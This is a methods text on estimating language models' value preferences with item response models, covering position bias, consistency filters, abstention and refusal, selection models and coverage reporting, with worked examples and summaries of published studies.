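The term *a*(θ − *d*) is the model's preference on one item, called *v* below. Earlier examples wrote it as θ. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. If *a* is 1 for every item, the equation is a Bradley–Terry model comparing the language model with the item.

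Each model needs its own *b* because models differ in how much the order of the options affects their answers. In Yazan's study, order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B, but it had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

Swapping the options makes the position bias, *b*, measurable. The average of the log-odds over both orders gives the preference, and half their difference gives *b*. With only one order, a preference of 1 and a bias of 0.5 would give the same log-odds as a preference of 0.5 and a bias of 1.

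The ten-item example shows how to get an estimate. Suppose that on all four unstable items the model picked whichever option came first. Together with the five items on which it always picked honesty, that makes nine of the ten when honesty came first, and five of the ten when it came second. If the items are all alike, with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, then

$$\theta+b=\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad \theta-b=\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}=0$$

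Both θ and *b* are therefore 1.10. This θ corresponds to a 75% preference for honesty with position bias removed, compared with 83% from the filter and 70% from half votes. With only ten items, the 95% interval is wide, from 47% to 91%. If the researcher drops the four unstable items, the model picks honesty in both orders on five of the six remaining items. The equation then gives 83%, the same as the filter, and a position bias of exactly zero, because dropping the unstable items removed all the evidence of position bias.

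### What an unstable item adds

When items differ, an unstable answer also says something about the particular item. The probability that a model picks the first slot in both orders is

$$\frac{1}{\left(1+e^{-(b+v)}\right)\left(1+e^{-(b-v)}\right)}$$

which is highest when *v* is zero and falls quickly once *v* is larger than *b* in either direction. Picking the first slot twice is therefore evidence that the preference on that item is small compared with the position bias.

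Suppose we estimate from the other items that a model's preferences are spread around *v* = 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that *b* is 1.5. The table gives the most likely preference on a new item after one answer in each order.

| Answers on the new item | Most likely *v* | As a preference for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 73% |
| Honesty twice | 1.54 | 82% |
| First slot twice | 0.77 | 68% |
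| Care twice | 0.00 | 50% |

The unstable pair lowers the estimate, but by less than two choices of care would. If the model had no position bias, the estimate would fall further, to 0.68, because only chance could explain the switch. With a *b* of 3, it would fall only to 0.91, because a model with that much position bias picks the first slot twice on most items.

If a model picks the same position on every item, its answers don't show which options it prefers. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 eight choices of taste, such as a name for a café, and its choices came out almost exactly even, at 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1. They could not tell whether the model was indifferent or kept picking the same position.

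If researchers can read a model's answer probabilities, they can estimate its preferences with ordinary regression. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. For the seven models with public weights, they presented 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders and averaged over the two orders to remove the position effect. Return and risk then explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log-odds. All 12 models were averse to risk.

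Buchanan and Foster also paired each of 170 portfolios with itself, so any preference had to come from position. Llama 3.1 8B was the least biased, with a split of about 58% to 42%, while Qwen3 14B picked one position nearly every time. But Llama also responded very weakly to the portfolios themselves. By a rough conversion from their estimates, position affected Llama's choices as much as about 8 percentage points of expected return would, and Qwen's as much as about 12. The two models are much closer by this measure, which, unlike the split, determines how many items a consistency filter drops.

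### Estimating position bias from verdicts alone

*BayesJudge*, the method Zhang and colleagues built for models that return only a verdict, adds the possibility of a tie. Each pair of texts has a preference θ and a tie parameter τ, and each judge has a position bias β. With the first text listed first, the probabilities of preferring it, declaring a tie and preferring the other text are in the proportions

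$$e^{\theta+\beta}\;:\;e^{\tau}\;:\;e^{-\theta-\beta}$$

Swapping the texts reverses the sign of β, so the log-odds between them are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other. The tie parameter cancels out of these log-odds, and β is half of *b* in the notation used here.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to pairs of news summaries. The table gives their estimates converted to *b*, where negative values mean a bias towards the second summary.

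| Judge | Estimated *b* | Pairs where it picked the second slot twice | Pairs where it picked the first slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.1 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 794 | 1 |

The estimates match the raw counts well in direction and order but are less reliable as exact values. Zhang and colleagues simulated verdicts from a judge with a β of 2.0, and the method estimated 1.40. They describe the result as accurate, but the estimate is 30% too low, and its error bar kept narrowing as more data came in.

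The starting assumptions, or *priors*, may have caused this error. The method assumed that preferences were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, but most of the simulated preferences were close to 2 or −2. When the better text came second, the position bias roughly cancelled its advantage. To match that, a method that underestimates the preferences must also underestimate the bias. Refitting with wider priors would test this explanation.

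Including the position term improved predictions. On held-out summaries, the full method assigned the observed set of verdicts a probability about 14% higher than a version with β fixed at zero did.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge would have declared a tie. Suppose a model picks honesty over care 60% of the time. It might never consider the two tied, or it might consider them tied in 40% of cases, favour honesty in 36% and care in 24%, and split the ties in the same proportion. No amount of forced-choice data would distinguish these possibilities. An item response model fitted to such data can show that preferences are weak, but not whether the language model would declare a tie if it could.

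### How sharply a model chooses

Two models can have the same balance point between honesty and care but differ in how firmly they choose on either side of it. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, capture this with a sharpness parameter *s* for each model. For two options, their equation amounts to

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=s_j\left[a_i(\theta_j-d_i)\pm b_j\right]$$

Suppose two models both have θ = 1 and no position bias, and every *a* is 1. The first has a sharpness of 1 and the second has a sharpness of 3. Both pick honesty half the time on an item with *d* = 1. On an item with *d* = 0, the first picks honesty 73% of the time and the second 95%. If that item is presented twice, a consistency filter would keep it 61% of the time for the first model and 91% for the second.

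Fei and colleagues fitted a version that handles any number of options to the answer probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions from 14 benchmarks. It included a third feature for each model, a pattern of guessing by position that increasingly determines its answers as questions become too hard for it. The full version predicted 70.7% of held-out top choices, compared with 67.0% for the best version without these additions. Removing the position term alone lowered the figure only to 70.6%, perhaps because the guessing pattern also depends on position. The ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy.

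Parts of the method depend on these benchmarks having correct answers. The guessing term depends on the question's difficulty, which Fei and colleagues calculate from the appeal of the correct option, and a value dilemma has no correct option. The rest of the equation only compares options, so it can be applied to value dilemmas once the researcher has decided which end of the scale means honesty.

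Fei and colleagues want to remove sharpness from tests of ability, since two models may know the same things but express different degrees of confidence. Sharpness also applies to studies of values, but there, how firmly a model chooses is often part of what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who reports only θ would describe the two models in the example as identical, although one picks honesty far more reliably on items with *d* = 0.

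Fei and colleagues showed each question in only one order, and researchers studying values should not copy this design. If all models favour the first slot, the equation fits the data equally well when the options in that slot are treated as more appealing. The position terms then measure only how models differ in position bias.

### Refusal first, then agreement

Researchers can also model whether a language model answers at all. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did so in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, using 105 statements about US social and economic policy. They tested GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, each in its standard version and in two versions they had trained, one on liberal texts and one on conservative texts. All six versions responded to every statement 105 times in their own words. Another language model then classified each response as one of four levels of agreement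 or as a refusal.

The first stage is a *two-parameter logistic model* of refusal. In its standard form,

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}},\qquad z=a_i(\theta-d_i)$$

The paper prints the denominator as 1 − *e*ᶻ, which can't be right because it would give a probability of −1.58 at *z* = 1 and 1.54 at *z* = −0.5.

The second stage is a *generalized partial credit model* of the answers that remain. It has a threshold between each pair of neighbouring levels, and applies the same logistic formula to the choice between them:

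$$P(\text{level }k+1\mid \text{level }k\text{ or }k+1)=\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}},\qquad z=a_i(\theta-d_{ik})$$

The printed version repeats the minus sign. It also conditions on a response of at least level *k*, which defines a different model. Wachter and colleagues fitted their models with mirt, an established software package, so these are probably errors in the write-up that did not affect the results.

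| Version | GPT-3.5 refusals | Llama 3.2 1B refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained on liberal texts | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained on conservative texts | 1.7% | 12.6% |

Among the answers that remained, the standard versions fell between the liberal and conservative ones. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models avoid political positions more than they take sides, and that earlier studies exaggerated the bias by forcing models to answer. The refusal rates support the first point, at least for these old or very small models. The evidence of balance is weaker for GPT-3.5, because it comes from the 7% of responses in which the model took a position. If GPT-3.5 tended to refuse when it would otherwise have taken the liberal side, its remaining answers would look more balanced than its underlying views. Wachter and colleagues fitted the two stages separately, so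 their analysis couldn't detect this.

### Joint selection models

The economist James Heckman published the classic remedy in 1979, and Berinsky's study of survey respondents without an opinion used a version of it. Applied to a consistency filter, it has two equations:

$$\text{stable if } w_i+u_i>0,\qquad \text{favours honesty if } x_i+e_i>0$$

*w* and *x* are predictions from the item's known features, such as its topic and length, and *u* and *e* are all other influences. The researcher sees the direction only for stable items, assumes that *u* and *e* are normally distributed, and estimates their correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, fitting the equations separately introduces no selection bias. If ρ is 0.5, 60% of items are stable and the model favours each side equally often overall, it would favour honesty on 63% of the stable items.

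To estimate ρ convincingly, the researcher needs a variable that affects whether an item is stable but not the model's preference. Suppose items about medicine are more often stable and more often favour honesty. Medicine might make honesty more attractive, or the same hidden influences might drive both stability and direction. Without a separate variable, the researcher can distinguish these explanations only by relying on the assumed normal curves. Changing such a variable changes the share of stable items but leaves the preferences alone, so if the share favouring honesty among stable items also changes, selection must be the reason.

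Randomised option order has two problems as a candidate. In a swap test every item appears in both orders, so order can't explain why one item is stable and another isn't. In a study of abstention with one presentation per item, order varies, but it can also change the direction of the answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports that moving the options switched 7.8% of items between answering and abstaining. Using a single fixed arrangement also changed the stereotyped share of the remaining answers by almost 2 percentage points.

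The question format fails for the same reason. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge 210 statements on topics such as abortion and income inequality. Support averaged 74.5% when the models gave ratings from 0 to 10, and 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Randomising the format would make it independent of the items' content, but the format would still change the answers. Paraphrases are safer, provided the researcher checks that they don't shift the average answer.

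The number of presentations is a better choice. A researcher could randomly give some items two presentations and others five. More presentations make it harder for an item to pass, but if each takes place in a fresh conversation, the model gets no information about how many there are.

A selection model is poorly suited to unstable items. It assumes that the hidden influences that make an item more stable also push its answer in one direction. But strong preferences for honesty and strong preferences for care both make items stable. If the model being tested has equal numbers of each, the correlation ρ between the hidden influences on stability and direction is zero, yet keeping only stable items still exaggerates both preferences. The researcher also has the answers to the unstable items and can include them in the item response equation. Selection models are more useful for refusals, where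 the answer is missing.

### Where the equation fails

Item response models usually need hundreds of respondents, and studies of language models rarely have them. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that calls for five times as many respondents as items, and counted 630 responses to each of their 105 statements, but these came from six versions of two models. Repeated sampling makes the estimate of each version's θ more precise, but leaves only six values of θ for estimating the properties of the statements. Lu and colleagues had 210 statements but only five models. Their estimate of the average bias against supporting a statement in the two-way formats was −1.0 in log-odds, still with a 95% interval from −1.7 to −0.4.

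Fei and colleagues report useful estimates of item properties from as few as five models, judged by how well the estimates predicted whether other models would answer correctly. Full answer probabilities help, because they carry more information than a single answer letter. A researcher with only a few models can also fit each one separately, so that no item property has to be the same for every model. Each model then has its own *b*, and its preference *v* varies across items with its own mean and spread. Standard software for mixed-effects logistic regression can fit each model this way.

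The correlated errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data are not independent respondents either. If a study includes several models from the same developer, the researcher should at least check whether the results hold when each developer's models are left out in turn.

A single θ also can't describe a model that is strict about lying to patients but relaxed about flattering colleagues. The equation can include several traits, each with its own *a* for every item, but six models can differ in at most five independent ways, and in practice the data would support only one or two traits. With few models, fitting each pair of values separately is safer.

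People at opposite ends of a scale sometimes give the same answer to a statement. For example, people on both sides of the immigration debate may reject the claim that there are more important issues to address. The standard equation can't represent this, because the probability of agreeing always rises or always falls with θ. *Unfolding models* can, because they let a respondent disagree for opposite reasons. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, point out two weaknesses of the most popular unfolding model. It forces the response curve to be symmetric, and it can't fit an item that both extremes strongly agree with unless the researcher first reverses the coding. Their model allows asymmetry and estimates from the data whether the extremes agree or disagree with an item.

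Ignoring the problem can lead to large errors in the estimates. *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) examines votes in the US House of Representatives, where members at the edge of a party sometimes vote against its bills in protest. A conventional model placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez near the middle of the 2019–2021 House, with 47.5% of members to her left. A model that allowed for protest votes placed only 3.2% of members to her left.

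Choices between two options are less vulnerable than agree-or-disagree questions. If options X and Y sit at points ψ on a line and a model prefers the nearer one, measured by squared distance, then the difference in their appeal is

$$-(\theta-\psi_X)^2+(\theta-\psi_Y)^2=2(\psi_X-\psi_Y)\left(\theta-\frac{\psi_X+\psi_Y}{2}\right)$$

This has the same form as *a*(θ − *d*), with *d* halfway between the options. The usual equation is therefore adequate for a choice between two fixed positions on one scale, but a benchmark of statements to accept or reject may need an unfolding model.

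The assumption that a model's position bias is the same on every item is the hardest to defend, given the opposing flips in *JEV versus LLMs*. The bias also depends on how the options are labeled. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which removing the option letters lowered a measure of GPT-3.5's uneven performance across positions from 5.5 to 1.0. An estimate of *b* therefore applies only to the model and prompt format used to obtain it.

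### Checking the model by simulation

Suppose a model has a 60% preference for honesty on every item (*v* = 0.4). On half the items it has a strong pull towards the first slot (*b* = 2), and on the other half an equally strong pull towards the second (*b* = −2). Whether honesty is listed first or second, the model picks it on 54% of all items. A researcher who assumes a constant *b* would estimate a position bias of zero and a preference of 54%.

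The error shows up in the switch rate. With a 54% preference and no position bias, the model should change its choice between the two orders on 50% of the items, but it changes on 78%. A researcher can check this on real data by generating artificial answers from the fitted statistical model and comparing them with the observed ones. The most useful comparisons are the shares of items on which the model chose honesty twice, care twice, the first slot twice and the second slot twice, calculated separately for each pair of values. Fitting the statistical model to some wordings and predicting the answers to the others is a stricter test, because a flexible model can reproduce the data it was fitted to.

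Good predictions don't prove that the estimates of θ and *b* are right. To test the estimates, the researcher should choose realistic values before collecting data, simulate answers for the planned number of models, items and presentations, and fit the equation to them. Over a few hundred repetitions, the average estimate should be close to the chosen value, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain it. The researcher should then repeat this with position biases that vary by item, models that share errors, and priors centred in the wrong place. If the estimates are too low, as in the *BayesJudge* simulation, the researcher should change the priors or the fitting method before using it on real answers.

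## Reporting abstention and coverage

Readers can judge a preference estimate only if they know what happened to every item, whichever method produced the estimate. Suppose a study puts each item to a model twice, with the options swapped the second time, and reports that the model picks honesty over care on 80% of the items it answers consistently. Both sets of results in this table would produce that figure.

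| Outcome | Replies in the two orders | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable for honesty | Honesty both times | 72% | 16% |
| Stable for care | Care both times | 18% | 4% |
| Unstable | Honesty once, care once | 6% | 50% |
| Abstained | No choice in at least one order | 4% | 30% |

An unstable answer differs from an abstention because the model chose an option each time, so the researcher can score both choices and use them to estimate position bias. When a model abstains, the choice is missing, and the researcher has to make an assumption to fill it in.

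Abstentions also differ in meaning. If a model answers "equal", the researcher can reasonably score the item as half a vote for each side. "It depends" suggests that the choice depends on a detail the item leaves out, while a refusal may hide a preference. A reply that software can't parse may not be an abstention. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, one version of the model gave 148 unparseable replies, and 42 of them contained a choice.

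Counting neutral replies as disagreement can reverse the result of a comparison. *Whose Side Are You On?* measured how often a model's answers to five differently worded questions agreed. Training Qwen2.5-14B to follow instructions lowered agreement from 56.5% to 54.2% when neutral and "not sure" replies were counted. When those replies were left out, the same training raised agreement from 63.0% to 70.3%.

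### What an abstention option changes

Survey researchers have long debated whether to offer a "don't know" option. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered the option to a random half. Everyone could skip questions, but people without the option did so 0.05% of the time. People with the option skipped or said "don't know" 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them said "don't know" about the estate tax.

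Average support fell from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents when the survey offered a no-opinion option. Among those who gave an opinion, support changed by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Comparisons between groups changed more. People who knew little about politics split almost evenly on the estate tax without the option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On infrastructure and abortion, offering the option reversed whether the least informed or the best informed were more supportive.

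Elkjær and Wlezien's explanation is that people without an opinion guess when they have to answer, which pulls their group towards an even split. An older explanation is that the option to abstain lets people who do have opinions avoid the effort of answering. The results fit the first explanation on some issues and the second on others. A comparison between two models could change in the same way if one guesses more often on close calls.

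The abstention rate can also help predict how confident the remaining answers are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, found that across 161 survey questions, the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in the average confidence of those who did answer. For a set of very similar questions asking for opinions of 12 politicians, it explained more than 90%. In the United States and Australia, Pew Research Center tested questions about world leaders and found that "don't know" options mostly drew people away from the moderate answers. An abstention option can therefore act like a mild consistency filter by removing weak opinions first.

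Language models use abstention options very unevenly. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on choices between demographic groups where the prompt gave too little information to decide. They then added the option "Prefer not to answer". The table shows some results for gender. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of substantive answers that favoured each side.

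| Model and task | Neutral replies when offered | Gap without the option | Gap with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, who gets an advantage | 92% | 77 | 33 |
| Llama 4, who gets an advantage | 38% | 22 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, who gets an advantage | 96% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, who made a toxic remark | 48% | 85 | 100 |

In Marcuzzi and colleagues' results for gender, the option changed the gap by at least five points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes up and sometimes down, although they call its effect marginal and say it rarely exceeds five points. Some of the remaining gaps are also based on very few answers. On one benchmark, a DeepSeek version of Llama 70B gave neutral replies 99.5% of the time, so its gap of 8 points is based on 0.5% of its replies. The results still support their main conclusion that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a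 model is unbiased.

Rankings may be less sensitive to abstention. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models contradictory facts from different types of source and let them reply that the question can't be answered. Most models still answered more than half the time, and 11 of the 13 ranked the source types exactly as they had under forced choice.

### Can models tell when to abstain?

Researchers can check whether a model abstains at the right times if they know which questions have an answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) described people's preferences to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked questions about those preferences. The descriptions gave enough information to answer only some of the questions. An unanswerable prompt might list some of a person's comparisons and ask about two items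 that no chain of comparisons connects.

The models did much worse on questions without a settled answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised such questions. When asked to compare two bundles of goods that the stated preferences could not rank, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Few replies mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

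Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks but could also cause too much abstention. On one task, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the answer followed from the description. These tests concern other people's preferences, so they don't show how well a model reports its own indifference. They do show that a model can abstain too rarely or too often, and a study of values has no answer key for checking which error a model is making.

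In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) report the share of excluded replies beside each score. They tested 26 models that grade answers to questions about images, and let three of them reply "N/A". In one test, they deleted the question, blacked out the image and measured how far the model lowered its grade, as a share of the largest possible drop. GPT-5 mini scored 0.34 when it had to give a number. With "N/A" available, it abstained on 87% of the samples and scored 0.15 on the rest.

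The lower score is misleading, because "N/A" is a sensible response to an answer without a question. If each "N/A" counted as a full drop, the score would be about 0.89. This problem is not visible in the overall figures. Across all nine tests, GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of samples and its score barely changed, from 0.612 to 0.595. Researchers therefore need to report coverage for each test or value pair as well as in total.

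The total abstention rate can stay steady even when a model switches between abstaining and answering on many items. In the Korean study, a model received 1,402 ambiguous questions about social groups, each asked with the correct response, "unknown", in three different positions. The abstention rate under one fixed arrangement of the options differed from the average over all three by only 0.21 percentage points. The switches described earlier affected 7.8% of the items, but most of them cancelled out in the total.

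Small changes in the total can still matter near a threshold. The study's preset target was at least 93% abstention. On the full set of 8,139 ambiguous items, the same model met that target under only two of ten arrangements of the options.

### Abstention as a trained habit

Training can teach a model to decline, so a high abstention rate does not necessarily mean that the model is uncertain. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared three models before and after instruction tuning and found that the share of neutral replies rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The tuned models may have been better at recognising posts that gave too little context, but it is at least as plausible that training taught them to prefer political neutrality.

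Training can also change abstention by accident. The Korean study trained copies of one model on the same 519 prompts, with either short rewritten answers or the original long ones, neither of which was meant to affect abstention. On average over three training runs, the short answers raised the share of ambiguous questions the model responded to by 0.8 percentage points, and the long answers lowered it by 1.5 points.

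Later safety training had a much larger effect. Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535 out of 8,139 items, mostly because the model abstained more often. It now abstained on 59% of the items it had answered with a stereotype and on 75% of those it had answered against one. As a result, stereotyped answers rose from 86% to 93% of the substantive answers. Reported alone, that increase would suggest that training had made the model more prejudiced, so the excluded share should be reported beside the score.

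Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether training could teach models when to be undecided. They asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them choose a coin flip instead. Models rarely chose it, and they rarely chose replacements for it such as "Both patients are too similar". The researchers then trained four small open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. None of these models had chosen the coin flip before training, but all chose it often afterwards.

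In more than 60% of the cases where the trained models flipped a coin, the person they were meant to predict had chosen a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person making the decision. Still, training made the models indecisive more often without teaching them to match human indecision closely.

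Abstention can still be meaningful. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), models had to compute a value from two specifications that disagreed, and could answer "uncertain". How often they abstained depended on which kinds of specification were in conflict, so abstention was not just a fixed habit of each model. However, training could also produce such differences if it taught models to avoid particular subjects.

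A researcher can test whether abstention tracks weak preferences by presenting the same items again without the option to abstain. If the model's forced choices split more evenly on the items where it had abstained than on other items, the abstention rate gives some information about preference strength. If they lean just as strongly, the model was probably abstaining for another reason. The refusal model described earlier can estimate how readily each model abstains, but it can't distinguish these reasons by itself. Without such a test, it is safer to report abstention as behaviour than as a measure of uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues report neutrality rates separately from their rankings, which lets readers make that distinction.

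### Coverage curves

A single cut-off for consistency gives one estimate at one level of coverage. Researchers who study *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer, instead drop the model's least confident answers step by step and plot the error rate against the share of questions that remain. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 factual questions correctly, including 57 of the 60 it is most confident about. Reducing coverage from 100% to 60% then cuts its error rate from 20% to 5%.

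For preferences, the researcher can rank items by how well the answers agree across presentations, then plot the estimate, instead of the error rate, against coverage. The earlier plot showed the same estimates against the strictness of the filter. In the example of honesty against loyalty, the share for honesty falls from 52% at full coverage to 35% at 19% coverage.

For factual questions, an answer key can show that the answers kept are more accurate, but there is no answer key for choices between honesty and loyalty. Plotting the estimated preference against coverage shows how sensitive the estimate is to which items remain. A steep curve is a reason not to apply the filtered score to the whole benchmark. A flat curve doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because a model that misreads every dilemma in the same way could produce one.

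Curves of score against coverage also allow a fairer comparison between models. If one model answers 90% of the items consistently and another only 50%, their filtered scores describe different fractions of the benchmark. The researcher can compare both at 50% coverage, although the most stable half may contain different items for each model. As with a filter, the researcher should use separate sets of answers to rank the items and to score them.

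Items without a choice can't contribute to the estimate, so the curve for a model that abstains on 10% of the items stops at 90% coverage. A minimum coverage, such as the 80% that Chetvergov and colleagues required, prevents a score from being based on only a few answers. The curve shows whether a different minimum would change the result much.

### A specimen report

Suppose a researcher compares two invented models on 300 items, with 100 for each of three value pairs. The researcher publishes these rules before collecting any answers:

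- Each model sees every item once in each option order, in separate conversations, and may answer "equal" or "it depends".
- The consistency filter keeps an item if the model picks the same option both times.
- An item counts as abstained if either reply contains no choice. The first such reply determines the type of abstention.
- The main estimate counts unstable items as half and leaves out abstentions. The filtered estimate is secondary.

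| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable for honesty | 42% | 60% |
| Stable for the other value | 12% | 24% |
| Unstable | 40% | 6% |
| Abstained | 6% | 10% |
| Of all items: refused | 1% | 1% |
| Of all items: "equal" | 2% | 4% |
| Of all items: "it depends" | 2% | 4% |
| Of all items: unparseable | 1% | 1% |
| Of all items: abstained in one order only | 3% | 4% |
| Main estimate for honesty (95% interval) | 66% (62–70%) | 70% (65–75%) |
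| Coverage of the main estimate | 94% | 90% |
| Filtered estimate for honesty (95% interval) | 78% (71–84%) | 71% (66–77%) |
| Coverage of the filtered estimate | 54% | 84% |
| Bounds on the share of items that favour honesty | 42–88% | 60–76% |
| Retention, honesty against care | 44% | 78% |
| Retention, honesty against loyalty | 64% | 88% |
| Retention, honesty against freedom | 54% | 86% |

The bounds are the worst-case bounds described earlier, with abstained items treated like unstable ones. A reader who treats "equal" as a tie can count those items as half votes in the main estimate.

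Model A scores higher on honesty in the filtered estimate, but Model B scores higher in the main estimate. The intervals overlap in both cases, so neither ranking is certain. The retention rates also show that the filter changed the mix of Model A's items. Loyalty dilemmas make up 40% of the items kept and care dilemmas 27%, although each type made up a third of the benchmark.

Because the bounds overlap too, we can't tell from these answers which model favours honesty on more items. They do support the narrower claim that Model B picks honesty in both orders on more items than Model A does (60% versus 42%), a difference too large to put down to chance.
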